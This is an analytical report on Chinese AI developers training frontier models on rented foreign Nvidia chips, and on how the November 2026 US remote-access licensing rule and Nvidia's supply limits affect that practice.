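| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | China | Owned | Strong: developer named the chips; unnamed people gave the place |
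| Pangu Ultra, Huawei | April 2025 | 8,192 Ascend chips | Probably China | Probably owned | Strong for the chips: developer's report |
| Seaweed-7B, ByteDance | April 2025 | H100s, 665,000 chip-hours | Probably outside China | – | Good for the chips: developer's report; weak for the place |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 512 H800s, reinforcement learning only | Probably China | – | Good for that stage: developer's report |
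| Kimi K2, Moonshot | July 2025 | H800s | Probably China | – | Good for the chips: InfoQ's account of the developer's work |
| Qwen, Alibaba, latest models in late 2025 | – | High-end Nvidia chips | Southeast Asia | Rented | Moderate: two unnamed people; version and stage unclear |
| Doubao, ByteDance, latest models in late 2025 | – | High-end Nvidia chips | Southeast Asia | Rented | Moderate: the same two people; large known leases make it plausible |
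| GLM-Image, Zhipu | January 2026 | Ascend chips | Probably China | – | Good: developer's statement |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Probably Nvidia chips; Blackwells alleged | China | Probably owned | Disputed: US official and press reports |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | July 2026 | Blackwells and probably Alibaba's 20,000 Nvidia chips | Thailand alleged for some | Alibaba's chips rented; Blackwells unclear | Moderate for Blackwells; weak for Thailand and for rental abroad |

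The developers' statements in the table are mostly about chips they could use openly in China. Developers would probably say little about foreign rental even if it were common, because a company gains little by advertising it. The Next Web notes that Chinese clients distanced themselves from the companies that bought chips for them, although the arrangements were legal. The lack of developers' statements about foreign rental is therefore weak evidence that it was rare.

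The table contains no well-documented case of a leading language model whose final pretraining run used rented foreign chips. Qwen and Doubao come closest. Two people said Alibaba and ByteDance trained the models abroad, which would ordinarily include pretraining, and ByteDance had access to enough chips for such a run. Moonshot's use of Blackwells for K3 is better documented, but there is weaker evidence that the final run took place outside China.

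### Training abroad and serving users at home

People who work in data centres told Caijing in August 2026 that many Chinese AI companies had compromised by training large models in foreign data centres and keeping less demanding inference in China. The industry calls this 外训内推, or "train outside, infer inside". One industry source had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect sites in Southeast Asia.

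The division follows from the chips available in each place. Experts told Caijing that China had plenty of low-end and mid-range computing power but lacked enough of the high-end chips needed to train very large models. Many of the weaker chips can still run finished models for users. A company that pretrains abroad can copy the finished parameters home and use its best domestic chips for other work.

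China limits exports of private data, so a model adapted to a local client's data has to be trained on it in China, industry insiders told the Financial Times. A bank that wants Qwen to work with its customers' records, for example, would need Alibaba to do that training in China. Developers that pretrain abroad therefore still need training chips in China for this work, although adapting a finished model takes a much smaller cluster than pretraining.

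User growth can also push training abroad. Huxiu reports that Doubao passed 200 million daily users and that serving them took computing power away from training, slowed the release of flagship models and led to higher prices. ByteDance can free chips at home for inference by training on a foreign cluster.

Alibaba and ByteDance serve overseas customers from foreign data centres, which are closer to them. Moonshot discussed renting chips in Europe mainly for inference, according to Tom's Hardware. Huxiu reports that Moonshot also negotiated over a share of revenue with US cloud companies that host its K3 model for their own customers. K3's parameters are public, so those companies can run it on their own chips, and Moonshot does not have to rent chips to serve those customers.

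Companies generally serve Chinese users from China and foreign users from abroad, but pretrain wherever they can get enough good chips, which for DeepSeek was China. The industry sources describe a common practice, but they do not estimate how many companies follow it or how much of their training takes place abroad.

### What Moonshot and DeepSeek can show

Comparing Moonshot with DeepSeek gives only weak evidence that Chinese labs can do without rented foreign chips. Moonshot searched for chips abroad, while DeepSeek used chips in China. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), DeepSeek's R1, built on V3, and Moonshot's K3 both performed close to the leading models of their time. But the two releases were eighteen months apart, and the computing power behind leading models grew considerably in between.

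In the summer of 2026, the lab that made K3 was ahead of DeepSeek. codepointer reports that K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. The next-highest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, with 51.1. DeepSeek-V4 is also open-weight, so it must have scored no more than that. K3 was only 2.8 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and at least six points ahead of V4. Some of its lead over V4 probably came from being released three months later.

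The gap cannot be attributed to rental either. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. K3 is also priced at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for V4 (Fortune, 2026). Prices are not the same as costs, but the difference suggests that DeepSeek put more weight on making its model cheap to run. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's answers. If that is true, some of K3's quality came from Anthropic's work rather than from Moonshot's chips.

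Moonshot had also raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of over $20 billion. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to Fortune, and Alibaba supplied chips as well as money. DeepSeek had the older stock of H800s and close help from Huawei. With only two companies and so many differences between them, it is impossible to tell how much the source of their chips mattered.

It is uncertain whether DeepSeek and Moonshot obtained their computing power in different ways. If the allegations are right, both labs used Blackwell chips, DeepSeek in China and Moonshot at least partly in Thailand. If Alibaba's 20,000 chips were in China and K3's final run took place on them, both labs pretrained in China. Moonshot's energetic search for foreign chips is good evidence that it wanted them, but much weaker evidence of where it trained K3.

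V3 alone is more useful evidence than the comparison. Its well-documented training on 2,048 owned chips proves that a Chinese lab could come close to the frontier at the end of 2024 without renting abroad. It does not prove the same for a model of K3's size in 2026, which may have needed around six times as much computing for pretraining. K3 would prove that renting was enough only if Moonshot had done its largest run on rented foreign chips.

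Comparing successive models from the same lab could provide better evidence. Moonshot went from K2 on H800s to a much stronger K3 with the help of Blackwells within a year, but it also changed the model's design, size and data. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher quoted by Huxiu, said Moonshot had built K3 while short of chips. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he told them, half-jokingly, that an ordinary OpenAI researcher might have thousands of H100-equivalents. More computing power, rented or owned, would probably have helped Moonshot.

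Moonshot and DeepSeek may differ more clearly in the chips they use for their next models. Two people told The Information that Moonshot was planning a K4 significantly larger than K3 and wanted more Blackwells for it. Huxiu reports that the lease in Indonesia, which was later cancelled, was meant for K4. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek will train its next major model on Huawei's chips.

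## What happened when the United States restricted rental in November 2026

Overseas rental became an unreliable way to train frontier models in November 2026. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the US government released it, and requires a licence for any rented cluster large enough for such training. That month Oracle cancelled Tencent's largest lease, and Moonshot gave up a lease in Indonesia. By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips. It is too early to tell how many running clusters will close, because the evidence covers only a few weeks and providers that already had Chinese tenants have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain licences.

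### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies to data centres in any country and covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case.

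Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. An owner therefore cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings. Putting US chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid it either, because the rule sets no minimum share of US content.

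Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Oracle can therefore bring more chips to Johor, Malaysia, without this licence, but it needs a licence for their use if ByteDance will rent more than 12 million TPP of them.

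The limit on remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social networks show to their users. This exemption is useful to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on a recommender. But recommenders can run on the same chips as language models, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running on them.

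### Chips that are already installed

Suppose an Australian bank rents 2,000 B200s in a Malaysian data centre. If a Chinese lab replaces the bank, the owner needs a licence because BIS treats the new use as a transfer, even though the chips stay where they are and another company imported them.

If the Chinese lab was already using the chips before the rule came out, the owner has 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS has not told owners to switch the chips off, but an owner that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which concern its future supply of chips. This penalty would be severe for Nscale, which is counting on about 200,000 new Nvidia chips and whose Chinese leases make up only about 3% of its contracts. A small provider with one Chinese tenant and no plans to expand has much less to lose.

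The owner must have the licence within 90 days, and the time BIS takes to decide counts towards the 90 days. That is about as long as a large final training run. A company that started a run of 10^26 FLOP on 15,000 B200s on the day the rule took effect could finish in 86 days, four days before the deadline. If it lost 13% of the time to hardware failures, as in the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster, it would need about 99 days and miss the deadline by more than a week. Many existing tenants can therefore probably finish the model they are training on a cluster, but they can't plan to train the next one there.

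### One limit for each customer or one for all of them

It is unclear whether the 12 million TPP limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage of the rule and for "companies" in others. The law firms' summaries also differ. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the limit as applying to an entity, whereas Morrison Foerster uses the plural and suggests that owners of several sites consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest. That advice makes most sense if the Chinese customers' use is added together. The word "aggregate" in the threshold does not resolve the ambiguity, because it may only mean adding up the TPP of the chips.

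The difference could matter a good deal to small companies. A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups provides about 1.6 million TPP to each and 15.8 million in total. It needs a licence if the limit applies to the total, but not if it applies to each start-up separately. A cautious provider will probably assume it needs a licence. The rule may become clearer, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up TPP as important subjects for comment.

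A frontier developer gains nothing from the more generous reading, because its own cluster would exceed the limit many times over.

### What a lab can train below the threshold

Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The B200s would fill 42 ordinary servers. The table shows how long some training jobs would take on a cluster of this size. The first three times are based on the developers' reported chip-hours, and the other two assume 40% utilisation.

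| Training job | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 | About 258,000 H800-hours | 14 days |
| Seaweed-7B, ByteDance's video model | 665,000 H100-hours | 37 days |
| Final run of DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million H800-hours | About 150 days |
| Model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 years |
| Run at the test size used for the leases | 10^26 FLOP | About ten years |

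Wiley thinks BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not wholly abandoned it. Under the limit, a small developer can still fine-tune a finished model, train a small one or run experiments. It could even repeat DeepSeek's final run from 2024 if it had five months and needed no second attempt. Small developers may still have trouble finding chips in Southeast Asia, because a Malaysian neocloud needs a licence for new hardware whoever the customer is. They could instead rent in Japan or Europe, or from an American cloud company's Asian sites.

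For a frontier developer, ten years is much the same as a ban. All the larger leases revealed so far are far above the limit of 12 million TPP. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are nearly seven times the limit if they match the B200, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s are 45 times the limit.

A lab might try to rent 333 B200s at each of 45 sites and combine them with a method such as DiLoCo. If Epoch AI's estimate of the losses from two and eight sites can be extended to 45, the lab would get a little less than half the effective computing power of a single cluster, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about six months. That delay would be tolerable if the software worked so far beyond its tested scale. But sites that share a training run and copy the model between them would probably count as linked, so the lab would need 45 providers that did not know what their chips were being used for.

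### From Nvidia's sales limits to new budgets

Chinese tenants had warning that rental might become harder. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to control it. In July Nvidia cut its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips by more than half and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). The US review of overseas rental that became public in August followed the release of Kimi K3, Stanciuc writes.

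The first effects in November came before the rule. Nvidia's demand that its partners sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies became public on 3 November, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. It was unclear whether partners had to obey, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026). The demand covered only new contracts, so it restricted growth more than existing use.

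Accounts also differ on what the 51% measures. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes it as a share of revenue. A provider could satisfy a limit on revenue but fail one on capacity. For example, if it rented 6,000 chips to a Chinese company at $2 an hour each and 4,000 to American companies at $3.50, it would earn about 54% of its revenue from non-Chinese customers, but 60% of its chips would serve the Chinese company.

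Oracle's cancellation of Tencent's lease removed far more computing power from a single customer than any other event reported that month. The Financial Times attributed it to US pressure. The US government can evidently end a rental by pressuring an American owner, whether or not a rule requires it. The cancellation is therefore strong evidence that Chinese companies risk losing access to computing power they rent, but weaker evidence of the new rule's effects.

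Reuters reported that other Chinese companies hurried to secure chips while they could. According to Downing, by 9 November it was becoming harder both to rent abroad and to buy Nvidia cards that complied with the export limits. A few days later, two people familiar with the process confirmed that the Commerce Department was finishing the rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. A company that signed a rental contract in those weeks may have gained less than it hoped. The 90-day period protects only data centres that were already providing computing power, so a contract for a data centre that opens in 2027 would need a licence from the start.

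Moonshot was in that position with its Indonesian lease. It dropped the deal the week the rule came out, losing the computing power it had planned for K4 but no running cluster. The rule was the most likely cause, given the timing. At 36,000 TPP per chip, any lease of more than about 333 chips would have exceeded the limit.

Nvidia then stopped supplying part of the region. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers were told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. The report originated with the Financial Times, whose sources said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens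 Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told local partners the suspension was temporary, but still predicts that data centre construction there will slow.

The suspension affects every customer of Southeast Asian neoclouds, including neoclouds with no Chinese tenants. If it also covers replacement servers, existing clusters will gradually run out of spares, which would be a particular problem for pretraining.

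Asian data centres are looking for American tenants, and the leases they sign could outlast the rule. If an owner leases its chips to a US company for five years, those chips will not be available to a Chinese lab in 2028 even if a later administration drops the licence requirement.

On 2 December, Reuters (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were redirecting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. This is good evidence that the largest tenants expect to rent less than they had planned, since they know their own contracts better than any outside analyst does. But it does not show that Chinese chips can do the same work. The companies may also have moved money because Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s, and they had yet to build working clusters with the 2027 money.

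### How easily each source of chips can fail

Overseas rental is the only source of chips that can leave a company with none the day it ends. The table compares it with the other sources that were still growing in 2026.

| Source | Risk to chips already in use | Risk to further supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas rental | The owner can cut off access at once | High: licences, Nvidia's limits and suspended shipments |
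| Licensed imports | Low once the chips are in China | High: Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, and Beijing held back approval |
| Smuggled chips | Moderate: they keep working, but Nvidia will not repair them | High: supply is illegal under US rules, and prices rose sharply in November |
| Chinese-made chips | Low | Moderate: output is growing, but some designers depend on foreign factories |

Chips a company already owns keep working after export rules change. When the United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, a company that already had 10,000 of them in China could keep using them. Similarly, DeepSeek trained V3 on its H800s about a year after Nvidia lost the right to sell that chip to China.

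But owning chips does not guarantee access to the next generation. The H200 licences, for example, do not cover Blackwell chips. A lab that can never add to its chips gradually falls behind. With 10,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, but a run ten times as large would take eight years. Leasing can give a company newer chips than it can buy, though for an uncertain time. The company can keep using the older chips it owns until they wear out.

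Chinese-made chips are less vulnerable to US restrictions than either, but they are not immune. The same November rule made it harder for foreign chip factories to rely on what their Chinese customers tell them about a design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The pause involved older 16- and 14-nanometre technology and mainly threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars. Huawei now relies on factories in mainland China for its AI chips, so it was probably much less exposed.

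### What a lab loses when its cluster closes

Suppose a lab is training a model with 10^26 FLOP on 15,000 rented B200s, and the owner cuts it off on day 60 of an 86-day run. The lab sends a checkpoint to China every few days, and the latest complete copy dates from day 58, so the lab loses two days of training. It can resume from that copy as soon as it has other chips, with about 28 days of training left.

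If finding and testing an equally large cluster takes four months, the model will be about 122 days late, with 120 of those days spent waiting for the cluster. The lab could lose much more if its only checkpoints were on the owner's servers, because it would have to restart training from the beginning. Storing a copy elsewhere costs much less than repeating the training.

The US government does not seem to have made it harder to bring such copies home. In the November rule, BIS deleted an export category for AI model weights (parameters). The Biden administration had created the category, but nobody had enforced it.

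A company that owns enough chips could finish training without waiting four months for a new cluster. With 10,000 H200s in China, about as many as several large internet companies obtained, it would need about 95 days at the same utilisation to do the work the rented cluster would have finished in 28. With only 2,048 H800s, the same work would take well over a year. These estimates assume that the chips are not already in use and that the training program runs equally well on the older hardware. Switching to Huawei chips partway through training would be riskier, because engineers would have to rewrite parts of the program and check that the model still learned in the same way.

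A large company with several clusters can therefore treat the end of a lease as a delay. For a lab like Moonshot, which has less computing power of its own and cannot easily pay for another long lease, the delay could last until a competitor releases a better model.

### Whether the rule will close the route

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and presents it as applying the logic of physical shipment to remote use (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule is likely to stop most frontier-scale rental. Its threshold is low and it applies everywhere, so Moonshot cannot simply go from Indonesia to a European data centre. Owners must also check who is behind their customers, and most owners need a steady supply of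 new Nvidia chips, which is worth more to them than a Chinese lease.

Governments also have a reason to cooperate, because BIS is considering import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia left such decisions to the data centres in 2025, but may find it harder to keep doing so if that endangers its other exports to the United States.

The opposing view is that BIS lacks the means to enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions BIS's enforcement capacity, the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. Bureaucracy Times is a minor site, but older evidence supports the doubts about enforcement. Chinese customers have already rented through shell companies, and Nvidia's inspectors could not account for all of Megaspeed's chips.

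The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called unprecedented in their experience, according to Stan. BIS, which did not draft the rule, now has to enforce it in a trade that it was still mapping in August.

The government could also deliberately continue to allow rentals. The same "case by case" standard applies to the H200, and the Commerce Department has been generous in approving chip sales to Chinese companies. If it treats rentals the same way, Tencent and ByteDance could keep much of the computing they rent. Needing a licence would still make their access less secure, because it would depend on a US agency's permission as well as on their contract with the chips' owner.

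Evading the restrictions should be easiest with small clusters. At the 2.1 kW per chip implied by Firmus's plans, 333 B200s draw about 0.7 MW, less than a thousandth of Johor's capacity at the end of 2025. Fifteen thousand B200s need more than 30 MW, and a building of that size is hard to hide from Nvidia or the local power company, though the tenant can still use shell companies to conceal its identity.

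But a Chinese lab that rents secretly has a weaker claim on its cluster than one that rents openly. It can hardly go to court if the owner breaks the contract, and a bank that learns who is really paying the rent may refuse to finance the chips. Even if enforcement is poor, the lab would take a considerable risk by planning a three-month final training run on a cluster that an inspection could close at any time.
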